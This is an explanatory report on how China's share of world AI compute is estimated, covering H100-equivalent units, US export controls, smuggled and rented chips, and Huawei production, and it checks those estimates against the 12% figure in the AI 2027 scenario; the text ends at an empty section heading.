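# China's share of world AI compute and its domestic chip capacity, compared with the AI 2027 scenario

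## AI chips, how they are counted, and the US controls on selling them to China

AI compute is the processing capacity of the chips that train and run AI models. The United States has most of the world's supply, and China has the second-largest share. Since October 2022, the US government has restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and the machines that make them, with the stated aim of slowing Chinese progress in AI and chipmaking. Researchers estimate China's share from company accounts, customs records, indictments and press reports, but not all researchers count the same thing.

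China's share of world compute matters a good deal to the plot of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues wrote for the AI Futures Project and published in April 2025. It follows the United States and China month by month through a race towards superhuman AI. In mid-2026, China has about 12% of the world's compute. Chinese spies steal a leading American model early in 2027, but by August DeepCent, the fictional leading Chinese AI company, is still advancing at only half the American pace, mainly because it has too few chips.

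### What an AI chip consists of

The word "chip" can mean either a die, which is a single piece of silicon, or the finished package that goes into a server. The package holds one or more logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and stacks of memory beside them, according to a 2026 comparison of Huawei and Nvidia by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in computing for AI.

Factories called foundries make logic dies by projecting patterns of light onto a silicon wafer, a step called lithography, and later cutting the wafer up. Each generation of manufacturing technology, or process node, is named in nanometres (7 nm, 5 nm, 3 nm), though the name is now more a label than a measurement. Later nodes fit more transistors into the same area, which allows more arithmetic. The finest nodes need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Export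 controls keep these machines out of China, so Chinese foundries have to use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and expose the same layer several times to get finer features, which makes production slower and more expensive.

Flaws that break dies land on a wafer more or less at random, so a large die is more likely to have one than a small die, and the yield (the fraction of dies that work) falls steeply with size. In an example from Epoch AI, if 70% of the dies for a 137 mm² phone chip work, the same density of flaws leaves only about 12% working at 800 mm², close to the largest die that anyone can print. Designers who want more computing power than one die can supply put several in the same package.

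AI chips need fast memory because a model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training, do not fit on the logic die, which must fetch them repeatedly as the model writes its answer. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of ordinary memory dies, called DRAM, that sits next to the logic die on an interposer, a slab of silicon with very fine wiring. The interposer's thousands of short wires make fetching fast because they carry far more data than the connections on a circuit board could. Mounting these parts together is called packaging. Nvidia's Blackwell generation joins two large logic dies and eight HBM stacks in one package. A company can finish only as many of these chips as its supply of the scarcest part allows.

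Nvidia and Huawei are designers, and other companies do most of the manufacturing for them.

| Step | For Nvidia | For Huawei's Ascend chips |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC (China); in the past also TSMC, through a front company |
| HBM | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | CXMT and the smaller XMC (China); Korean stacks from stockpiles or smugglers |
| Packaging | Mainly TSMC | Chinese packaging firms |
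| Lithography machines at the foundry | ASML, both EUV and DUV | Mainly ASML, DUV only |

Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, and AMD sells chips that compete with Nvidia's. In China, Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu also design AI chips, and they compete with Huawei for the same domestic supply of memory.

### The H100-equivalent

Counting chips one by one is misleading, since a new chip can do many times the work of an old or deliberately weakened one. Most estimates therefore use the H100-equivalent (H100e), after the Nvidia chip that was the most common in AI data centres in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, defines it this way:

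H100e per chip = the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's peak 8-bit operations per second

The H100's peak is 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. "8-bit" means that each number in the calculation is 8 bits long. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process, and Epoch AI chose 8 bits because the major laboratories now commonly use that length. The peak is for "dense" calculations, so it excludes the higher speeds that chipmakers advertise for data with many zeros, which a chip can skip.

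Nvidia weakened the H20 so that it could sell the chip in China. The H20's peak is about 296 trillion operations per second, roughly 0.15 times the H100's 1,979 trillion. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, puts Chinese purchases at 1,495,352 H20s and converts them to 223,658 H100 equivalents (H100e). Most of the values below come from dividing ChinaTalk's other H100e totals by its chip counts; the figure for the Ascend 950DT is Epoch AI's.

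| Chip | Designer | H100e per chip (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | Nvidia | 0.32 |
| H20 | Nvidia | 0.15 |
| H800 | Nvidia | 1.0 |
| B200 | Nvidia | 2.5 |
| Ascend 910B | Huawei | 0.34 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 0.77 |
| Ascend 950DT | Huawei | 0.5 |

One B200 counts as about 17 H20s on this scale, so a fairly small number of smuggled B200s can add as much compute as a large number of legally sold H20s.

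The 910C has no native support for 8-bit floating-point numbers, so Epoch AI compares its 16-bit speed with the H100's 16-bit speed (989 trillion operations per second). But the H100 runs twice as fast in 8-bit floating point as in 16-bit, and the 910C gets no such speedup. The ratio of 0.77 therefore overstates the 910C's speed relative to the H100 for models that run in 8-bit floating point.

AI 2027 has its own version of the unit. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the scenario's supplement on chips, divides a chip's "total processing performance" (operations per second times the length of the numbers in bits) by about 15,800. Since 1,979 × 8 is 15,832, the two definitions agree for any chip with an 8-bit rating. But *Compute Forecast* counts only chips that score at least 4,000, roughly a quarter of an H100, and that also meet a minimum for performance per unit of die area. The H20 scores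 about 2,370, so a strict reading of this definition excludes all of those million and a half H20s, which Epoch AI and ChinaTalk include. The scenario's percentage may therefore not be directly comparable with later estimates.

All of these figures measure theoretical peak arithmetic speed and leave out memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data. Huawei sells two variants of the Ascend 950 with the same logic dies, and both count as half an H100, although the 950PR has a memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second and the 950DT has 4. Leaving out bandwidth undervalues the H20. Nvidia gave that chip high bandwidth, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at inference, the work of running a finished model for users.

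The unit also ignores networking. Large training runs use thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results, and a chip with slow links sits idle part of the time. The H800 has slower links than the H100 but still scores 1.0 because its arithmetic speed is the same. The unit ignores software too. Epoch AI judges Huawei's CANN far less mature than Nvidia's CUDA, so Ascend chips probably reach a smaller share of their rated speed in practice than Nvidia chips do. Overall, the unit probably overstates China's Ascends and understates the value of its H20s for inference, and no single correction factor would fix both.

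### Stock and flow

A share of compute can refer to the stock, which is all the chips in existence at a given date, or to the flow, which is the chips added over a quarter or a year. The two shares can differ widely because the industry is growing fast. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

If growth is steady and no chips are retired, the stock also multiplies by 2.5 each year, and the latest year's output makes up 60% of it. A country's share of the stock can therefore fall quickly when it gets only a small share of new chips. For illustration, a country that starts a year with 12% of the stock and obtains 3% of that year's new chips ends the year with 0.4 × 12% + 0.6 × 3%, or 6.6%. After a second such year its share is below 5%, even though it has lost no chips and bought more in the second year than in the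 first.

*AI Chip Sales* estimates the stock of chips by adding up deliveries, without subtracting chips that have worn out. It counts a chip once it is ready for installation, which can be weeks or months before it is used. In most of its 90% confidence intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound.

### Where a chip is, who owns it and who uses it

If a Singaporean cloud company owns 10,000 B200s (25,000 H100e) in a Malaysian data centre and rents them to a Chinese AI developer, the chips are part of "China's compute" only if compute is counted by user rather than by location or owner.

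Chips in Malaysia that a Singaporean cloud company owns and rents to a Chinese company can be counted under any of the three countries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) sorts large systems by location, which would place these chips in Malaysia. It puts China at 15% of the performance in its dataset and the United States at about three-quarters, but warns that many of the machines are open to remote customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented compute to the cloud company, so it would count the chips as Singaporean. Its "China" category covers only chips that mainland companies bought through official channels, plus Huawei's chips. Smuggled Nvidia chips are in a separate category that readers must switch on. ChinaTalk would include the rented chips in China's total because it counts chips outside China that Chinese companies can use remotely.

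Smuggling and renting chips also differ legally. Smuggling a chip means physically moving it into China in breach of US rules. Renting the same model of chip abroad is generally legal, subject to checks on the customer and the purpose, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). For an AI developer, smuggled and rented chips can be close substitutes, so an estimate that covers only one of them can miss much of the computing power available to Chinese companies.

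### The export controls, October 2022 to January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. Its earlier measures targeted particular companies. It put Huawei on the Entity List, a list of foreign firms that suppliers need a licence to deal with, and in 2020 it extended US jurisdiction to any firm, anywhere in the world, that used American technology to make chips for Huawei. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes the shift from these measures to rules covering all of China.

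That shift came on October 7, 2022. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the bureau required licences to sell advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, to China. It also sought to limit China's ability to make such chips. Suppliers needed a licence to equip any Chinese factory that made logic chips with modern transistors at 16 or 14 nm and below, or memory chips beyond set levels. The bureau would normally refuse these licences for Chinese-owned factories. Americans also needed a licence to work in support of any Chinese factory making these chips.

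The chip rule covered only chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips, so a chip with slower links was exempt. According to the Congressional Research Service, Nvidia cut the link speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second for the A800 and H800, which otherwise closely resembled the banned models. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, used H800s for its models.

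A year later, on October 17, 2023, the bureau closed this gap with *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023). Whatever its link speed, a chip now needed a licence if it exceeded the old performance limit or a new limit on performance density, which is performance relative to die area. The density limit was meant to stop designers from avoiding the controls by selling smaller chips in greater numbers. Controlled chips also needed a licence for sale anywhere in the world if the buyer had its headquarters or its ultimate parent in China. Because the new limits, like the H100e, were based on arithmetic performance, Nvidia responded with the H20, which had far less arithmetic performance but kept high memory bandwidth.

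The US placed export controls on HBM on December 2, 2024, as announced in *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). Until then, a Chinese designer could buy Korean memory stacks and package them with its own logic dies. The rule covered foreign-made HBM because the bureau claimed authority over products made with American technology, as it had done against Huawei. The package also controlled 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software, some of which let older machines produce advanced chips, and added 140 entries to the Entity List. Chinese buyers had expected the HBM rule, and Epoch AI estimates that they stockpiled about 13 million stacks in the last months of 2024.

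Two more rules followed in the final days of the Biden administration, one of which dealt with foundries. TSMC had made dies that ended up with Huawei, and BNN Bloomberg's *US Unveils New Rules to Restrict Flow of Advanced Chips to China* (2025) reports the allegation that a Chinese company, Sophgo, was involved. According to *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025), the rule required a foundry to get a licence to export certain advanced chips unless an approved designer vouched that they fell below the limit, or a trusted factory or packaging firm checked the number of transistors in the finished product. The bureau put Sophgo on the Entity List the same day.

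The other, the AI Diffusion Rule, would have set up licensing for advanced chips across most of the world, capped computing power for many countries, and restricted Chinese access through foreign clouds. Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of it, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025). Two days before that date, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule, so Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips through foreign clouds. The administration has also changed which chips Nvidia can sell to China, first restricting the H20 and later agreeing to allow the stronger H200.

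## What AI 2027 assumes about China's chips

Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025, a month before the Trump administration withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, so they had to forecast export rules as well as chip supply. In the main passage on Chinese compute, headed "Mid 2026", China keeps about 12% of the world's AI compute by smuggling banned Taiwanese chips, buying older ones, and making its own, which are about three years behind the frontier. The older hardware is harder to work with, and getting enough of it is a constant problem. The fictional Chinese company DeepCent has models about six months behind the best from OpenBrain, the American leader in the scenario.

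According to a footnote, China has 3 million H100e in mid-2026, up from 1.5 million a year earlier. Of the increase, 2 million Huawei 910Cs provide 800,000 H100e (about 53%), about 60,000 smuggled GB300s provide 450,000 (30%), and around 1 million legally imported chips provide 250,000 (about 17%). The footnote's examples of legal imports are Nvidia's H20 and the B20, a weakened Blackwell chip that the press expected Nvidia to make for China.

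### What each chip counts for

The footnote omits the conversion rates, which can be calculated by dividing each H100e figure by the number of chips. The last two columns of the table show what the same chips would be worth in H100e at their rated speeds.

| Source, mid-2025 to mid-2026 | Chips | H100e in the footnote | Implied H100e per chip | H100e per chip at rated speed | Total at rated speed |
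|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled GB300s | 60,000 | 450,000 | 7.5 | about 5 | 300,000 |
| Huawei 910Cs | 2,000,000 | 800,000 | 0.4 | 0.77 | 1,540,000 |
| Legal imports | 1,000,000 | 250,000 | 0.25 | 0.15 (if all are H20s) | 150,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | | | 1,990,000 |

A GB300 combines two Nvidia Blackwell Ultra AI chips with an ordinary processor. A rate of 7.5 for the module works out to 3.75 per chip, 50% more than the 2.5 for a B200. That figure may come from the 50% gain Nvidia advertised for 4-bit arithmetic. In 8-bit arithmetic, a Blackwell Ultra chip is about as fast as a B200, so the module's rate would be about 5.

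The gap is widest for the 910C. ChinaTalk's totals, which use Epoch AI's data, work out to 0.77 H100e per chip, nearly twice the scenario's 0.4. A 910C performs roughly 760 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so Dean's definition of the H100e also gives 0.77 (760 × 16 ÷ 15,800).

The 0.4 figure could come from at least two calculations, and the footnote doesn't make clear which was used. AI 2027 may have compared the chips at 8-bit floating point. The 910C gains no speed from switching to 8 bits, so its 760 trillion operations a second are 0.38 of an H100's 8-bit rate. This comparison is harsher on the 910C, but arguably fairer for models that run in 8 bits. Alternatively, the 2 million may be dies. Each 910C contains two logic dies of about 665 mm², according to Epoch AI, so 2 million dies would make 1 million finished chips, worth 770,000 H100e in total.

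Two million finished 910Cs in twelve months is a very large number. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, considers a case in which Huawei makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and 2 million in 2026. It calls these assumptions "very aggressive", and the 2025 figure is double the highest public estimate. If production ran evenly through each year, even this case would yield only 1.4 million chips between mid-2025 and mid-2026, enough for 1 million 910Cs but not 2 million.

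A million legally imported H20s would come to 150,000 H100e, so the footnote's figure for legal imports must include some faster chips. The footnote lists H20s even though they fall below Dean's minimum of about a quarter of an H100, so the scenario evidently did not apply that minimum strictly. This makes its total easier to compare with later estimates that include H20s.

### From 3 million H100e to 12%

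Calculating China's share requires an estimate of the world's stock of AI compute, which Dean forecasts by multiplying two trends. Chips become 1.35 times as efficient each year, based on Epoch AI's historical data, and the number of chips, measured in H100-sized pieces of silicon, grows 1.65-fold. Packaging and HBM limit the growth in chip numbers, because TSMC has wafers to spare. Dean expects the capacity for each to double every year, then divides by 1.2 because the products are getting harder to make.

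Together, the two trends give growth of about 2.25-fold a year. World output is 11 million H100e in 2025 and 25 million in 2026, and the stock rises from 18 million at the end of 2025 to 40 million at the end of 2026. The stock rises by less than the year's output because Dean assumes that chips last about four years. Epoch AI, by contrast, never removes old chips from the total in its database.

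If the world's stock grows at a constant rate, it reaches √(18 × 40), or about 26.8 million H100e, in mid-2026, and China's 3 million is 11% of that. Linear interpolation between the two year-ends gives 29 million and a share of 10%. China's share would be exactly 12% if the world had 25 million, which it reaches around the end of May under constant-rate growth. The constant-rate method gives a world stock of 12.4 million in mid-2025, of which China's 1.5 million is 12.1%. The published 12% is therefore a fair rounding, perhaps slightly generous. Over the year, China's stock doubles while the world's grows 2.2-fold, and China gets about 10% of the new compute.

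The doubts about conversion rates affect the estimate of China's share less than the supply of Huawei chips does. At rated speeds, China would have 3.5 million H100e, or about 13% of world AI compute. If there were really 1 million 910Cs instead of 2 million, it would have 2.7 million H100e, or about 10%. Without any Huawei chips, its share would be about 8%.

### How the compute forecast divides the world's chips

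Dean also estimates China's share by starting from companies instead of types of chip, looking first at who owns the world's AI compute and then at who uses it.

| | End of 2024 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| World stock | 8.5 million H100e | 100 million H100e |
| Owners: ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu | 9% | 8% |
| Owners: "rest of the world" | 9% | 5% |
| Users: China | 14% | about 13% |

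Dean expects the four big Chinese firms' share of world AI compute to fall by only one percentage point in three years, to 8%. Export controls make buying chips a little harder for them, but he expects enforcement to stay poor and Chinese factories to make many chips, about three years behind Nvidia's in quality. Because the world total grows so fast, the four firms' compute has to grow from about 770,000 H100 equivalents to 8 million for them to hold that 8%.

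Counting compute by user, Dean credits China with everything the four firms own and about half of what the "rest of the world" owns, because much of the latter is in Malaysia and Singapore, where Chinese companies probably rent it or smugglers pass it on to China. Each group owns 9%, so China's share comes to 13.5%, which Dean gives as 14%. About a third of China's 2024 share therefore depends on a judgement about South-East Asian data centres, and the forecast includes no count of chips or contracts to support the one-half figure.

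The same calculation gives 10.5% for 2027 (eight points plus half of five), but Dean's figure is around 13%. Dean does not explain the difference. It could come from smuggled chips held by other Chinese companies, since the forecast says that smuggling makes China's total "significantly higher" than the holdings of the big four, or from counting a larger fraction of the South-East Asian chips.

The two routes also differ in whether they count chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Dean's 14% includes them. The scenario's footnote is about compute "in China", and its three sources are all chips that physically arrive there or that Huawei makes. It does not list rented chips. If the footnote's chips are all in China and the rented ones are additional, Chinese companies in the scenario can use more than 12% of the world's compute.

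### 12%, 13%, 14% and 15%

The documents' figures differ partly because of this change in what they count and partly because they are for different dates. The 14% is China's use of compute at the end of 2024, and the 13% is its use at the end of 2027. The scenario's 12% is for mid-2026, though Dean's summary also gives "around 12%" as a roughly constant share for the whole period.

Dean also forecasts 12% for a narrower measure, which counts only the Chinese compute used to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. Chinese companies use much of their compute for ordinary business, such as recommending videos. Dean expects the AGI part to reach 90% of China's compute by the end of 2027, and 90% of China's 13% share is about 12%.

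The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, a post answering readers who thought the scenario had underestimated China, gives a higher figure. It puts the 2024 shares of advanced AI chips at about 75% for the United States, about 15% for China and 10% for everyone else, and predicts little change through 2027. The post says a survey of more than 500 AI supercomputers agreed with this split. The percentages match those in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which sorts machines by location. This match gives the figures only limited support, because Dean reaches a similar number by including chips located outside China.

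The post also estimates that compute costs Chinese companies about 60% more than it would without the controls, and cites reports that they spent about a quarter as much as American companies on AI chips in 2025. If American companies pay the lower price, they get 4 × 1.6 = 6.4 times as much new compute, which is more than their fivefold lead in existing compute. If the rest of the world's share is still 10%, China's share of new compute would be about 12%. These figures therefore suggest that China's share of all compute would decline slowly from 15%, which puts it not far from the scenario's figure.

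None of these gaps is large compared with the uncertainty. Dean labels the relevant parts of the forecast "uncertain but informed" and says public information is scarce.

### What the story does with the share

Compute matters so much in the plot of AI 2027 because the AI Futures Project thinks clever researchers cannot make up for a lack of chips, which they need to test their ideas. In its model, AI systems that enlarge the pool of top-level research talent a thousandfold speed up progress only 25-fold, so it expects a two- to fourfold Chinese advantage in talent to make little difference.

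In the scenario, China responds by pooling its chips. The government starts to nationalise AI research in mid-2026, and a collective led by DeepCent gets almost half of the country's compute, nearly 1.5 million H100e. The rest runs the internet economy or sits in small, scattered clusters. More than 80% of new chips go to a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, and the share passes 90% by the end of the year. It is lower at first because companies that do not want to give all their compute to the national effort have already secured many large orders for other purposes.

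In February 2027 the zone has 2 million H100e, 40% of China's total. By August it has 5 million, or 60%, and DeepCent uses another 15% of China's compute elsewhere for less important work. These percentages imply that China has about 5 million H100e in February and 8.3 million in August. OpenBrain has twice DeepCent's compute early in the year. In August OpenBrain has 20% of the world's compute, all of China has 10%, and American companies together have 70%. Dean forecasts a world total of about 80 million H100e in the last months of 2027, so a 20% share would give OpenBrain 16 million, more than three times the zone's 5 million in August.

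China can stay within months of the United States with 10 to 15% of the world's compute, against 70 or 75%, because no single American company has close to 75%. *Why America Wins* gives Google about 15% of the world's advanced compute, not all of it for AI, OpenAI 5 to 10%, and DeepSeek barely 1%. The chips a developer controls limit the size of its training runs and the number of experiments it can try. Five rivals with 5% each will repeat much of one another's work, and none of them can train a model that needs 25%.

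If China pools 10 of its 15 percentage points of world compute in one project, the leading American project will have 15 to 20%. The gap is then 1.5 or 2 to one between the projects, compared with five to one between the countries. Similarly, in Dean's figures, China's use of compute for AGI rises from 2 or 3% of the world total in 2024 (the forecast gives both) to 12% in 2027. Its share for all purposes slips from 14% to 13%, so the whole gain comes from moving chips away from other work.

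The closeness of the race therefore depends more on an assumption about Chinese politics than on one about Chinese chips. AI 2027 treats this assumption as favourable to China, because in the scenario China quickly pools nearly all its compute while the United States barely pools any. The United States could also pool its compute. In the scenario, US officials draw up plans to seize the data centres of OpenBrain's competitors under the Defense Production Act, which would raise OpenBrain's share of world compute from 20% to 50%. Pooling also helps only if different kinds of chip can work together, a problem that DeepCent mostly solves within a month or two with help from the stolen American model.

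The AI Futures Project's short summary of the scenario can mislead because it puts 10% of the world's compute in the zone itself. In the full text, China as a whole has 10% in August 2027, and the zone's 2 million H100e in February are 4 to 5% of Dean's forecast for world compute.

### Later grading and revisions

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (early 2026) found that quantitative measures of AI progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. Seven of the 15 graded predictions were about compute, and compute growth was "mostly on pace". The possible exception was the largest training run, because the project guessed that no company had yet trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, from February 2025. The post discusses total compute growth and the leading companies but not China's share. The scenario's passage on mid-2026 was not yet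 due for grading.

The scenario's official text still has the 12% figure. A note that the authors added in November 2025 concerns the date of AGI and does not address chips. Their next scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), recommends what governments should do, so it does not serve as a revised forecast.

One indirect sign of a revision comes from Europe 2031, a separate scenario about European AI policy. Europe 2031 draws on the AI Futures Project's forthcoming work for its own compute forecast. It projects that world compute will grow more slowly than in the 2025 forecast, mainly because of a shortage of EUV lithography machines, and that China's share will rise to about 15% by 2031.

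That 15% is a share of electrical power, in gigawatts, and is not comparable with the scenario's 12% of H100e, because Chinese chips use more electricity for the same computation. The Europe 2031 team puts China's current share at about 11.5% in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100e, which implies that Chinese hardware draws roughly 2.5 times as much power per H100e as everyone else's. If that ratio held until 2031, 15% of the power would be between 6 and 7% of the H100e. *AI 2027* assumed a much smaller gap. Its Chinese zone needs 2 gigawatts for 2 million H100e and later 4 gigawatts for 5 million, only about 1.4 times Dean's world average for power per H100e.

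## Estimates of China's total stock of AI compute

The scenario's 12% is for the middle of 2026, but the most thorough estimates of China's compute are for the end of 2025. If China's stock grows at a constant rate between the footnote's two dates, it reaches about 2.1 million H100e by the end of 2025, nearly 12% of the 18 million that Dean expected the world to have. Researchers have since estimated the actual stock by adding up chips, by inferring it from how Chinese companies use chips, and by listing large data centres. The Chinese government also publishes a total, in a different unit.

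### Adding up the chips

In April 2026, Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk added up the chips that Chinese companies had obtained by every known route, including those they rent abroad. The total came to 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

| Component | Median (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) | Part of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
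| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | 16% |
| Chips designed in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | 32% |
| Chips outside China, used remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | 36% |

The estimates of these four components differ greatly in reliability. The estimate of legal purchases is the most reliable, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies that report their sales. Company reports also give reasonable counts of Chinese-designed chips, though the conversion to H100e is less certain. Smugglers and cloud companies don't publish what they supply to China, so Zakaria simulated smuggled and rented compute, drawing each unknown at random from a plausible range many thousands of times. The estimate for rented compute is the largest of the four and the least certain.

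The range for the total is wider than it needs to be. Its ends are almost exactly the sums of the four low ends and the four high ends, but all four estimates are unlikely to be badly wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent, a 90% range would be about 2.2 to 4 million. That assumes the ranges for the four components are right, and they may not be. Zakaria's median estimate of chips smuggled in 2025 rose by 30% when a single large case came to light.

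### Working backwards from demand

Nick Corvino, also of ChinaTalk, asked how many chips China would need for all the AI work it does. The answer was again about 2.8 million H100e:

(237,000 ÷ 0.55 + 128,000) ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

The 237,000 is the number of H100e that would have to run around the clock to serve every Chinese chatbot, business customer, recommendation feed and surveillance system. Business customers who reach models through an API (a direct software connection) are the largest category, at about 50,000. Corvino started from OpenAI's disclosure that around 200 organisations each used more than a trillion tokens (word fragments) a year and about 9,000 used more than 10 billion. At 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour, those customers need at least 41,000 H100e. Corvino then added guesses for the other American suppliers and assumed that Chinese demand is 40% of American demand.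 Some 300 million casual users need only about 1,000 H100e. Corvino is least confident in the figure of 45,000 for surveillance, military and industrial uses, because they leave little public trace.

Chips that serve users are idle some of the time because demand falls at night and companies keep spare capacity for peaks. Corvino assumed that they are in use 55% of the time, which raises the estimate from 237,000 to 431,000.

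To estimate the compute needed for training, Corvino took the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model, increased them by half in case DeepSeek had understated them, and scaled the result up to cover five large developers, ten medium-sized ones and five state or military bodies, plus video, image and driving models. This gave 298 million H100e-hours a year. A training cluster that runs four months a year at 80% of capacity supplies 2,336 hours per chip, so the work needs about 128,000 H100e.

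These steps give a minimum of 558,000 H100e. A final step multiplies that by five, to about 2.8 million, because Corvino assumed that only 20% of China's whole fleet is in use at any moment, with the rest in transit, awaiting installation, idle between training runs or in reserve. Corvino based the 20% on conversations and on the range other people had proposed. Assuming 10% would give 5.6 million, and assuming 30% would give 1.9 million.

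Zakaria and Corvino compared their numbers only after finishing, so neither adjusted an estimate to match the other. Their agreement is still weak evidence, because Corvino could have matched any supply-side total between about 2 and 5.5 million by making a different but equally defensible guess about idle chips.

The last step also seems to count some idle time twice. If 20% is the share of all chips working at a given moment, the estimate should divide the number of working chips by 20%, but the 558,000 already includes servers that idle 45% of the time and training clusters that are unused for eight months of the year. Inference keeps 237,000 H100e busy, and training averages about 34,000 over the year (298 million hours ÷ 8,760). Dividing the total of 271,000 by 20% gives only 1.4 million H100e.

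The two totals may not cover the same chips, either. Corvino describes the fleet as every chip China has ever purchased, which would exclude rented chips, and Zakaria's total without rented chips is 1.8 million. The demand-side work is more useful as a rough minimum. China probably couldn't do the AI work it visibly does with much less than half a million H100e.

### The world total and who owns it

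Calculating China's share from any of these numbers requires a world total, and nearly everyone uses Epoch AI's. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported the first version in January, at more than 15 million H100e. Later counts give about 20 million. Most of the increase probably reflects a later cut-off date, because Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales at about 16 million at the end of September 2025 and 20 million at the end of December.

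Not all of those chips were running at the end of 2025. About 16 million H100e were in operation if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. Zakaria's 2.8 million counts chips delivered to China, whether or not they were running, so dividing it by 16 million would overstate China's share, at almost 18%. The delay does raise China's share of working compute slightly, because the world's stock tripled in 2025, faster than China's, and a larger part of it was still waiting to be installed.

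The world total covers only five chip designers, and Huawei is the only Chinese one. Zakaria's count includes about 200,000 H100e from smaller Chinese designers, so strictly the world total should be higher by the same amount, though this would barely change China's share.

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google alone owned about 25%, or 5 million H100e. From the same data, Epoch AI found that the combined share of the five largest American owners (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. The 5% figure for China excludes smuggled and rented chips. It also predates a correction, described in Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), that removed about 1 million H100e of double counting from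 the world total. The correction raises China's share by only a quarter of a percentage point.

### China's share at the end of 2025

With a world total of 20 million H100e, China's share depends mostly on which chips count as Chinese.

| What counts as China's compute | H100e | Share of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Chips bought through official channels, plus Huawei's | about 1 million | just over 5% |
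| All chips inside China, including smuggled ones | 1.8 million | 9% |
| Chips inside China plus chips rented abroad | 2.8 million | 14% |
| The same chips as in the top row, measured by electric power | (not applicable) | 11.5% |

Counting chips inside China comes closest to the definition in the scenario's footnote. By that count, China had about 9% of world AI compute, compared with the nearly 12% the scenario implied. The gap is partly due to a smaller Chinese stock (1.8 million H100e instead of 2.1 million) and partly to a larger world total than Dean expected. The gap is well within the margin of error, since the ranges for the three components inside China add up to between 1.1 and 3 million H100e. Epoch AI's higher estimate of smuggling, 660,000 H100e, would alone raise China's share to 10%.

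If rented chips count, the 14% is in line with Dean's forecast of 13 to 14% for the compute that Chinese companies use.

ChinaTalk's estimate is only partly independent of Epoch AI's, because Zakaria took Nvidia's legal sales, Huawei's output and the world total from Epoch AI. Customs records are a more independent check, at least for imported chips. About 10% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in China and 72% is in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on an October 2026 analysis. The 10% includes the chips China makes itself.

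### Why measuring by power raises the share

The 11.5% is the figure in gigawatts from the Europe 2031 team. It covers the same chips as the 5%, so the whole difference comes from the higher power use of Chinese-owned chips. If China has a share *s* of the world's H100e, and its chips draw *r* times as much power per H100e as everyone else's, then

share of power = *s* × *r* ÷ (*s* × *r* + 1 − *s*)

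If *s* is 5% and *r* is 2.5, the result is 11.6%. A country could raise its share on this measure by replacing good chips with worse ones while keeping its computing speed the same.

Part of the inefficiency comes from older manufacturing. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs on Ascend 910B and 910C chips. It has 81,000 H100e with 170 megawatts of power, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100e. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 supported about 1.7 million H100e, or 1.1 kilowatts per H100e. The Horinger figure is higher even though it excludes cooling. Nvidia's H20 adds to the inefficiency because Nvidia cut its arithmetic speed by much more than its power draw.

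The 11.5% excludes smuggled chips, which make up about 3% of world compute and are mostly efficient recent models. If they use an average amount of power, including them would raise China's share of the world's AI power to about 14%. Europe 2031 measures power partly because it is useful for planning electricity grids, but power is a poor measure of how much AI work a country can do.

### Surveys of large clusters

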